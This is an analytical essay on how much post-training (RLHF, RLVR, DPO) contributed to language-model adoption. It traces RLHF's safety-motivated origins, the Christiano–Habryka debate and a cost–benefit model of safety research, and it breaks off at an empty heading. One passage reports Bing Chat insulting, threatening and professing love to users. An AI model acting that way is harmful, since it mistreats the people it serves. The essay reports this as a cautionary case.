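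In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they would know what the base models had already learned. The training data were artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range made the models more reliable but did not help them solve more of those problems when given 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps did help them solve new problems, including some with 15 to 20 steps. Starting with problems of 17 to 20 steps did not help because they were too hard.

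The models also needed some earlier exposure to the new setting. For example, reinforcement learning could carry a skill from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. This worked if the new setting made up at least 1% of the pre-training data, but failed at 0.1%.

These results could explain Yue's findings if the Qwen models had already seen plenty of similar maths in pre-training. But the experiments used models with only 100 million parameters and artificial problems, so they show how reinforcement learning can add abilities, but not how often it does so in commercial models.

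Models learn little from very hard problems under GRPO because when every attempt fails, every advantage is zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the model worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average score with 256 attempts was 9.8 points above that of the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions came from a teacher model, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

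Reinforcement learning may add more skill when a model can use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model on questions that require two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77 and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A version trained to imitate correct searches on the same data solved 73.

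The gain over the starting model is weak evidence. After training, the model solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the one trained by imitation missed, while the reverse happened only once. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment did not test a base model.

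None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the training was brief by commercial standards. Yue's own training run produced fewer than half a million attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. The results are good evidence that much of the early gain from RLVR was greater reliability, but weaker evidence about what much longer training does to a much larger model.

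The distinction also matters less on long tasks. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will finish about one task in 200. At 99%, it will finish about 60% of them. With 200 steps, the first agent would succeed less than once in a billion attempts and the second about 13% of the time. The second agent has learned no new kind of step, but people can use it for tasks that are too long for the first.

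### DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a test of demand

DeepSeek released V3 around Christmas 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both used the same base, so comparing them comes close to a test of how post-training affects demand. The table shows Similarweb's estimates of daily visits, from TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*.

| Date | Daily visits to DeepSeek | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2024 | 88,200 | Before V3 |
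| 25 December 2024 | 336,800 | About when V3 came out |
| 29 December 2024 | 1 million | Days after V3 |
| 25 January 2025 | 8.2 million | Five days after R1 |
| 28 January 2025 | 49 million | The day after technology shares fell |
| 31 January 2025 | 29.2 million | Three days after the peak |

Five days after R1's release, daily visits were about eight times their late-December level, so R1 could have added at most roughly seven million daily visits by then. The true effect was probably smaller, because visits had already tripled in the four days after Christmas and may have kept rising until R1's release.

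Most of the increase came later. Visits rose sixfold between 25 and 28 January. DeepSeek did not change its main model in those three days, but publicity about the company grew. On 27 January, Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's claim of low training costs had moved share prices across Asia. Visits then fell by 40% in three days, as one would expect if many people had come out of curiosity. Outages may also have driven some people away. ChatGPT had 121.9 million visits on 31 January, more than before the surge, so DeepSeek had not simply taken ChatGPT's users.

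The app's figures are just as hard to interpret. The app came out on 10 January, and Appfigures estimated in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) that it passed a million downloads in about two weeks. Sensor Tower estimated that more than 80% of its downloads up to late January came in the previous seven days, as reported in All Global News' *DeepSeek AI Chatbot Surpasses ChatGPT in App Store Rankings*. Those seven days were roughly R1's first week, but news coverage also took off that week, and the app had been out for only ten days before R1 arrived.

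Many people who downloaded the app may never have used R1. SBS's *What is DeepSeek?* described the assistant as running on V3, and users had to switch on R1 themselves. No company or analyst has published how many did.

Price was another attraction. R1 was free, while OpenAI charged for full access to o1, its closest rival. *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China's ChatGPT Rival*, an Appfigures analysis of user reviews, described DeepSeek's rise as that of a free alternative to ChatGPT. R1 also showed its reasoning as it worked, while OpenAI hid most of o1's. The earlier Appfigures article particularly praised the way R1 reasoned. That reasoning came from post-training, but showing it to users was a product design decision.

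Even without these problems, the comparison would not show how much demand would disappear without post-training, because both models were post-trained, though in different ways. V3 was already a tuned chatbot and had learned some of its reasoning from the R1 series.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

The study of 100 trillion tokens of developer traffic on OpenRouter found that reasoning models grew from a negligible share at the start of 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. These models depend on post-training for much of their reasoning, so this was a large shift in use towards models with skills added by post-training.

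Token counts make the shift look larger than it was, because reasoning models write far more text per request. If they used ten times as many tokens per request as other models, they would account for half of all tokens while handling only one request in eleven. Developers were also releasing fewer strong models without reasoning, so some customers who moved to a reasoning model just wanted the newest one.

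Spending on coding agents is better evidence, because businesses presumably pay for them to get work done. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code, its coding agent, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its public release. In February 2026, Anthropic put the figure above $2.5 billion. By comparison, GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next lines of code, would have brought in less than $50 million a year from its first 400,000 subscribers.

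A programmer could ignore a bad suggestion from Copilot, but an agent has to find the right files, change them, run the tests and fix its own mistakes, often without help. Few people would pay for an agent that went wrong every tenth step. Training on tasks with automatic checks is a good way to make agents more reliable, because programming work already includes tests that can serve as those checks.

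The difference in revenue still doesn't measure what RLVR contributed, because base models had also improved enormously since 2022, companies had grown used to paying for AI, and Claude Code costs many customers far more than Copilot's original $10 a month. Anthropic has not published how well an agent would have sold if it had been built on the same base model with only older kinds of tuning. Coding agents are also a strong example of how post-training and base capability depend on each other, since a weak base model would rarely produce a correct solution for reinforcement learning to reward.

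### Instructions and reasoning in pre-training data

It has also become harder to say where pre-training ends, because many developers now add a stage called mid-training between it and post-training. Zhang and colleagues describe mid-training as training on higher-quality text or text in the form of instructions, often with the same goal as pre-training, predicting the next token. In their experiments, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone with the same compute. Lambert notes that mid-training and better data mixtures are making base models more flexible.

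The DeepSeek researchers also acknowledged that V3's base model had been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning before R1-Zero's training began. Some of it may have come from other language models.

Yue and colleagues give an example of what such a base model can do. They asked the untuned Qwen2.5-7B how many of a town's 900 residents owned all four items on a list. In one of its many attempts, the model calculated a negative number of people, wrote that this was impossible, and tried again. It found another contradiction and changed its approach before reaching the correct answer of 73. The model had not undergone reinforcement learning, which many people associate with this kind of self-correction.

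Comparing a recent base model with its tuned version understates the value of material first created for post-training, because some of that material is now in the pre-training data. If a company moved a million example dialogues from supervised fine-tuning into pre-training, the finished model might behave much as before, but its base would do better on its own and tuning would appear to add less. Comparisons with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained before chatbot answers were common on the web, avoid most of this problem but are of little use for judging current models.

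The same issue complicates the dispute over whether RLVR adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that their base models could already produce most of the solutions that RLVR made common. The base models may have learned those abilities from ordinary books and web pages, or from worked solutions that developers added in preparation for reinforcement learning. If they learned from the worked solutions, then what the base models can do is partly a result of work on post-training.

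## How much is owed to safety-motivated research

RLHF, the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT, came largely from research on how to make AI systems do what people want. If RLHF raised demand for language models, part of that increase is due to people who were worried about AI. Their share depends on how much better RLHF was than the best substitute and how soon someone with other motives would have developed it.

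"Safety-motivated" describes why researchers did the work, not whether it made AI safer. Some safety researchers think RLHF did harm by speeding up the industry.

### From Atari games to InstructGPT

The method began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour was better. They trained a reward model to predict the choices, and used reinforcement learning to train the agent to score well on it. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, linked that difficulty to fears that AI systems would pursue goals that conflicted with human values.

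Christiano and colleagues cited work on learning from preferences going back to 2011 and said their algorithm took the same basic approach as two earlier papers. Those papers had dealt with much simpler tasks, and Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with modern neural networks. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

Paul Christiano later explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought training on human evaluations was the simplest plausible way to align AI, but he expected simple versions to run into serious trouble. He wanted a working version so that researchers could start on the fixes. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human evaluations were too expensive to be practical. He tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't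 good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI, started a larger team for language models the next year.

That team's first results came in September 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. About 5,000 human choices were enough to change the model's writing style, and judges preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time. When trained to summarise, the model mostly copied whole sentences even after 60,000 judgements, and judges did not prefer its summaries to the first three sentences of the article.

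*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that judges preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by the people who posted them 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries accounted for about a third of RLHF's lead over supervised training in the 6.7-billion-parameter models. The team described its methods as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns" about misaligned AI.

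Christiano says this work made the method look ready for commercial use, and that some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. In its announcement, OpenAI called RLHF a method "we helped pioneer in our earlier alignment research". Schulman gave the same history in a 2023 interview with Manke for the University of California, Berkeley. He credited OpenAI's safety team with the 2017 paper and the summarising work, and said he had then decided to "jump on the bandwagon".

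The lineage is therefore well documented, and several of the same people worked on more than one stage of it. The motives became more mixed as the work approached a product, since InstructGPT was also meant to serve paying customers. The InstructGPT project also produced OpenAI's early supervised models, so removing safety-motivated research from the history would remove some of the work on supervised tuning as well as RLHF.

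### Similar work done for other reasons

In the same month as Ziegler's paper, Böhm, Gao and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University published a similar method in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They wanted to replace ROUGE, a standard score that counts the phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They found that more than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were not rated as good by people. They trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 summaries, then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer to score well on it. People rated the resulting summaries above those of the best supervised systems.

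Böhm and colleagues were trying to improve summaries and gave no safety motive. Their paper is strong evidence that others would have combined a learned reward with reinforcement learning for text anyway. Ziegler and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. OpenAI added a much larger language model and, with InstructGPT, training on a wide range of customers' requests. A university group would have struggled to pay for either.

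Instruction tuning also had origins outside safety research. Google researchers published FLAN in September 2021, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, released T0 the following month. Both groups wanted models to perform better on tasks the models had not been trained on. OpenAI had been selling instruction-tuned models since January 2021, so by these dates it led by eight or nine months. But GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN or T0 datasets did no better than GPT-3 with a good prompt, so another developer would still have had to learn to tune on customers' actual requests.

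Google's LaMDA, which was trained on contractors' judgements without reinforcement learning, was probably a closer substitute for ChatGPT. Google's motives were not purely commercial, since contractors rated LaMDA's replies partly on safety, but safety mainly meant avoiding harmful or biased replies. Google had also announced an earlier chatbot, Meena, in January 2020.

| Date | Work | Developer | Main aim |
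|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Learning from preferences in games and simulated robots | OpenAI and DeepMind | Teaching AI complex goals, with misalignment as a stated concern |
| September 2019 | RLHF on GPT-2 | OpenAI | Making reinforcement learning practical and safe |
| September 2019 | Learned reward for summaries | Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan | Better summaries |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | Better conversation |
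| September 2020 | RLHF for summaries | OpenAI | Better summaries, and partly long-term alignment |
| May 2021 | LaMDA announced | Google | Open-ended conversation |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | Better results on new tasks |
| October 2021 | T0 | BigScience | Better results on new tasks |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the API default | OpenAI | Following users' intentions |

By the end of 2021, developers without a long-term safety motive had most of the ingredients of a tuned assistant, though none had put a general one on sale. This timing suggests that a substitute for the safety-motivated research would have arrived, but it is unclear whether that would have taken months or years.

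### Christiano and Habryka on what RLHF was worth

Christiano published his post in January 2023, partly to respond to the criticism that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making it more profitable. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments.

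Habryka's first premise, that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and so accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, is historically wrong. As Christiano replied, ChatGPT also had a stronger base model, and OpenAI had released other tuned models between the two.

Christiano thought three things mattered more than reinforcement learning: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, it had made the model much easier to access, and the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He believed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Supervised training is also post-training, so his argument against the importance of reinforcement learning is compatible with post-training mattering a great deal.

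Habryka doubted that supervised training could have replaced RLHF. He argued that good training examples would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over the kind of controversial statements that had caused trouble for earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that written examples give finer control over what a model learns, though he accepted that supervised training performs worse. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were weak.

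Habryka's next premise was that no unconnected lab had built RLHF, so nobody could call its invention inevitable. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it was nearly two and a half years. The only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. But Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow doesn't show that an unconnected lab would have built RLHF.

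Christiano replied that even without his own earlier work, Schulman's team would have done RLHF "or something else equally good". Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was speeding up commercialisation. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's recollections partly support both men's views. He told Patel that GPT-3 had led him to change what his team worked on, as Christiano supposed, but he told Manke that he had seen the potential of a research direction the safety team had already opened.

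The lack of rival systems is also weaker evidence than it seems. Christiano said that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have developed it once it did. Meta released an RLHF version of Llama 2 in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT. By then Meta could read OpenAI's papers and see how popular ChatGPT was, so its release shows that RLHF was quick to copy, but inventing it without that help might have taken much longer.

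### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's launch was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable at first. He said the public would have discovered what language models could do sooner or later, probably with GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. He said it would therefore make more sense to ask how much money the launch had brought forward and by how long.

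He also objected that if one launch gets credit for so much, then so should OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, GPT-3 and many other causes, and the total will far exceed the investment there was to explain. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't refute Habryka's figure. The losses from removing complements can add up to more than the whole, as a commenter noted with the example of two co-founders who could not have succeeded alone. Christiano himself later pointed out, in defence of Habryka's estimate, that independent causes can each have large effects without a contradiction. If 100 of them each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical movement in the total, in billions of dollars, is

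$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

Simply adding the effects would give 1,000. Many causes push in opposite directions and partly cancel.

Habryka then explained that his number came from a guess that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside Google and Microsoft. He thought this total could vary by about half, and that successful products explained about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion. After seeing Habryka's broad definition of investment, Christiano said he would probably agree, since $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total, which would make $10 billion a much larger share.

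They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

| What would not have happened | Whose estimate | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |

Most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates comes from how much they thought the money would speed up AI. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks. Habryka thought ChatGPT's $10 billion would do three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Multiplying the two estimates gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race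 between Google and Microsoft.

The "few days" covers one person's work rather than the launch, so it isn't comparable with the other two estimates. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks by his figures. If Christiano was right that supervised dialogue training would have done about as well, RLHF accounts for very little of his 1 to 4 weeks. Neither man had data to support his conversion from dollars to weeks, and both said they were guessing. The figures also measure the speed of AI development, which could change by only a week even if the number of people using chatbots changed by many millions.

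In a footnote added long after the post was published, Christiano wrote that he still thought RLHF was great but that people overestimated its practical effect compared with other training techniques. He thought there was a better case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train language models in the first place. If their work did contribute to base capability, an estimate based on RLHF alone would understate their effect on adoption.

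### Supervised tuning against reinforcement learning

OpenAI sold both a supervised GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, and an RLHF one, text-davinci-003, so comparing them partly tests whether supervised training would have been nearly as good as RLHF. OpenAI's model list, reposted in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), says the two have "similar capabilities". According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Leike said text-davinci-003 got higher preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model.

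Scale AI compared text-davinci-002 with the newer text-davinci-003 on 250 restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, which the models had to label positive, negative or neutral. With four labelled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. With no examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and about equal to what the older model achieved with examples. The newer model was also much better at writing poems that rhymed. Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had a reason to present the model well, but it also published the result that favoured the older model.

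Reinforcement learning therefore added little on this task for developers willing to write examples, but it added a lot for people who typed a request without examples, as most ChatGPT users do. This supports Habryka's position more than the phrase "similar capabilities" suggests. One user in the thread had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT's dialogue was clearly better on its first day. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

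The two models may differ in more than the training method. Commenters noted that OpenAI could have used newer data or other improvements for text-davinci-003. The models were also eight months apart, and OpenAI would have learned something in that time.

The confusion over text-davinci-002 was an accidental test of whether people could tell supervised training from RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes months of discussions with dozens of people about the model's odd habits, on the assumption that RLHF had caused them. Nobody had corrected the mistake. A later post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* (2025), accused the company of misleading readers for ten months of 2022. A reply argued that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, although its documentation was easy to misread. Many people who studied the model closely took supervised training for RLHF, but they might have noticed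 a difference if the API had offered an RLHF model for comparison.

It is also unclear whether text-davinci-002 counts as a substitute for RLHF research. OpenAI trained it partly on model outputs that contractors had rated highest, using the same human feedback data as InstructGPT. Commenters in the thread disagreed about whether this was a kind of reinforcement learning. Some thought it was, because the model produces answers, people score them, and training makes the best ones more likely. Schulman similarly told Patel that repeated supervised tuning, the substitute he suggested, would look "a bit more like RL" than ordinary imitation.

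The test therefore supports Christiano's view of the algorithm more than his view of the research as a whole. Developers could probably have done without PPO with a modest loss of quality. They would have found it harder to do without people judging the model's own answers, which was central to the safety team's work from the beginning. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the supervised GPT-3 model may be a better guide to how much quality they would have lost without those judgments, because the supervised model learned only from written answers. That figure doesn't show what several more rounds of supervised training would have achieved.

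### Bing Chat

Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, and within days users were publishing conversations in which it insulted them, made threats or declared its love. Habryka saw this as a test of the disagreement. He believed Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and the result seemed to him "economically unviable". He predicted Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

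In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the writer known as Gwern suggested that Bing Chat was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF, and that its ability to add web search results to the prompt made it still less predictable. Gwern later edited the comment to say that others had confirmed the lack of RLHF.

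Microsoft confirmed the part about GPT-4 in March 2023. The timing also fits. *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search* says that OpenAI shared its new model with Microsoft in summer 2022, and that users in India were complaining in November 2022 that Sydney was rude. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more work to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers.

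Whether Bing Chat was trained with RLHF is less certain. A New Yorker article about Microsoft and OpenAI mentions RLHF in describing how the model was prepared, which contradicts Gwern's account. Gwern thought the article was mistaken because Bing Chat repeated itself the way base models do. Microsoft has not published a full description of the training.

Bad behaviour can't settle the question, because RLHF did not reliably prevent it. Schulman told Patel that the early GPT-4 assistants OpenAI held back as too erratic had been through the same reinforcement learning as its instruction models. OpenAI then spent months improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Bing Chat's problems may have come more from the lack of that extra work than from the lack of any particular algorithm.

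Even if Microsoft used only supervised training, it may have used it badly. A commenter in the thread pointed out that neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA repeated itself as Bing Chat did, although both lacked RLHF. Another guessed that supervised training and RLHF differ only modestly in producing good answers, but more in avoiding bad ones. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning can directly penalise a bad answer while supervised training only shows the model good ones. It would also explain why OpenAI's two models scored so similarly on ordinary benchmarks. One threatening reply can matter more to a company worried about its reputation than a small gain in average quality.

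Microsoft kept Bing Chat available but limited the length of conversations, since long ones were more likely to go wrong, and continued to work on the model. The product was an embarrassment, but it was still usable with that limit. The episode is better evidence that rushed tuning is harmful than that a chatbot is impossible to sell without RLHF.

### Simpler methods and the later recipes

PPO lost its central place in post-training soon after ChatGPT made it famous. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They mentioned the need for safe and controllable AI, but they argued for DPO mainly on its simplicity, stability and performance.

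DPO relies on a fact about the penalised reward that InstructGPT's training maximised. For any reward model, the best possible tuned model is one whose answers differ in probability from the starting model's in a way that reveals the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels out. Substituting the rest into that loss gives

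$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is again the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. Training can then adjust the language model directly. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer ten times as likely and the other half as likely. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is about 0.57, and further training will push it higher.

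DPO supports Christiano's view that simpler methods could replace reinforcement learning, and it appeared only six months after ChatGPT. But its derivation starts from RLHF's objective, and it still needs people to compare answers, so it can't show how quickly the field would have reached preference training without the safety team that developed RLHF. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, also began as a modification of PPO that DeepSeek's researchers made to save memory while training models to do mathematics.

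*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how post-training changed from 2022 to 2026. In 2022 and 2023, the standard recipe was supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024, open models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO and, in some cases, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while companies with closed models used many stages of RLHF. Reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025. By 2026, some developers were training many specialist models and using them to teach a single general one.

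Much of this later work aimed at solving harder problems, and automatic checks often replaced human judgement. The safety team's early work on reward models and human comparisons is more relevant to how ChatGPT learned to converse than to how a coding agent learns to pass tests. It therefore probably deserves more credit for the chatbots of 2022 to 2024 than for the agents that companies pay for now.

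## What this implies for the value of safety research

Helping to make chatbots popular is only part of what the research behind RLHF was worth. A piece of safety research can lower the risk of a catastrophe and let people benefit from AI sooner. It can also bring dangerous capabilities closer. Its value is the two gains minus the harm:

$$V = \Delta p\,L + b\,s\,\frac{m}{12} - w\,h$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, and $L$ is the harm a catastrophe would cause. The yearly benefit of language models is $b$, $s$ is the part of that benefit that would be missing without the new technique, and $m$ is the number of months before someone else would have supplied the technique. Dangerous capabilities arrive $w$ weeks sooner, and $h$ is the harm from losing one week of preparation.

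| Evidence | Where it enters | What could erase or reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost if developers used the best substitute | $s$ | The extra use harms people, as flattering answers can |
| Time until another developer would have found the technique | $m$ | A rival was about to release the same thing |
| Compute-equivalent gain on hard tasks | $s$ and $w$ | The skill that makes a model useful also makes it dangerous |
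| Weeks by which powerful AI arrives sooner | $w$ | Earlier, weaker systems give people more time to prepare |

Win rates and retention help estimate only $s$, not $\Delta p$. A training method that hides a fault without removing it makes a catastrophe more likely, so $\Delta p$ can also be negative.

### The yearly benefit

Revenue misses much of the value people get from free chatbots, so economists prefer to measure consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI produced $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024. They compared this with about $7 billion of US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In a talk, Collis gave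 the calculation as 82.3 million users at $98 a month for 12 months.

The $98 comes from a survey. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked roughly 1,500 AI users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value. Between the two surveys, the average rose from $98 to $124.50 a month. The number of users also rose, so the total went from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives an annual total of $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, because the average value fell slightly.

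A minority of users account for most of the total value. In March 2026 the median user would have given up the tools for $11.48 a month, less than a tenth of the average, while about 12% of people surveyed refused even $500. In Collis's figures for 2024, 44% of users would have given them up for $1.

The team capped each person's valuation at $500. The median and average they report imply a curve that falls very slowly. If that curve continued, raising the cap to $1,000 would add about 60% to the total, and removing it would make the average infinite. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the keenest users would accept. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they stand to lose something.

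These figures leave out users in other countries and much of the benefit to businesses. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make US output 1.5% higher by 2035. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is about $450 billion a year. The survey figures also don't subtract harm that users don't notice, such as harm from bad advice they enjoyed.

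### A calculation with ranges

Suppose safety research brought part of this benefit forward by a few months, and all the later growth moved forward with it. If $b(t)$ is the yearly benefit at time $t$, $T$ is today and $\tau$ is the shift in years, the gain so far is

$$\int_0^T b(t)\,dt - \int_0^T b(t-\tau)\,dt = \int_{T-\tau}^{T} b(t)\,dt$$

The right-hand side is the benefit over the most recent $\tau$ years. Similarly, someone who starts a job a month early, and gets every pay rise a month early, is ahead by the latest month's pay, not the first month's. So the calculation should use the current benefit, even though the research ended years ago.

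The middle value for the yearly benefit is the July 2026 estimate. The low value is half that, in case people overstate what they would accept, and the high value is 60% more, to account for the higher cap. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit depended on RLHF. A share of 10% would fit Christiano's view that supervised tuning would have worked nearly as well, and 90% would fit if the public had little use for models tuned that way. The number of months ranges from one, if another developer was close behind, to 24, if Habryka was right that no unconnected lab was near.

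| Input | Low | Middle | High | Gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $92 billion | $183 billion | $293 billion | $11 billion to $37 billion |
| Part that depended on RLHF | 10% | 30% | 90% | $8 billion to $69 billion |
| Months brought forward | 1 | 5 | 24 | $5 billion to $110 billion |

The gain is about $23 billion with the middle values, $0.8 billion with every input at its low value, and $527 billion with every input at its high value. The number of months has the largest effect, and it is the input that surveys and usage data can't supply. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of a long delay, because the benefit was smaller in 2024 and 2025 than it is now. Allowing for that reduces the $110 billion to about $77 billion, which is still the largest figure in the last column.

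The result also assumes that the lag from a late start would have persisted. If companies had caught up fully once they had the technique, only the benefit lost during the delay would count. Nobody estimated consumer surplus for early 2023, but if it was $20 billion a year, the middle values for the other two inputs would give a benefit of $2.5 billion.

All of these sums are small next to the risk terms. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, a rise of 0.023 percentage points in its probability would cancel a gain of $23 billion. If ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI four weeks closer, the top of Christiano's range, the gain would disappear if each lost week added about 0.006 percentage points to the risk.

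Researchers discuss much larger changes in risk than these. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that political will and significant investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Even 7% is about 300 times the change that would cancel the middle estimate. So whether RLHF research did good overall depends mostly on its effects on risk. Better estimates of its popularity could settle this only if the risk effects were tiny or happened to cancel out.

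### What the developer gets and what everyone gets

Companies decide what to fund based on what they expect to earn, which can be far less than the value they create for society. Collis calculated that about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024 went to consumers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an older estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the late twentieth century. A tuning method that cost $1 billion to develop and created $10 billion of value would be a very good investment for society, but a developer that earned 7% of that value would lose $300 million.

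Competition can push spending the other way. If better tuning wins a million subscribers from a rival, the company gains their fees, but the subscribers gain only the difference between two similar products. A company also bears little of the harm from bringing dangerous capabilities closer, since most of it would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. So a method's revenue doesn't show whether it is worthwhile or harmful.

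### Whether alignment pays for itself

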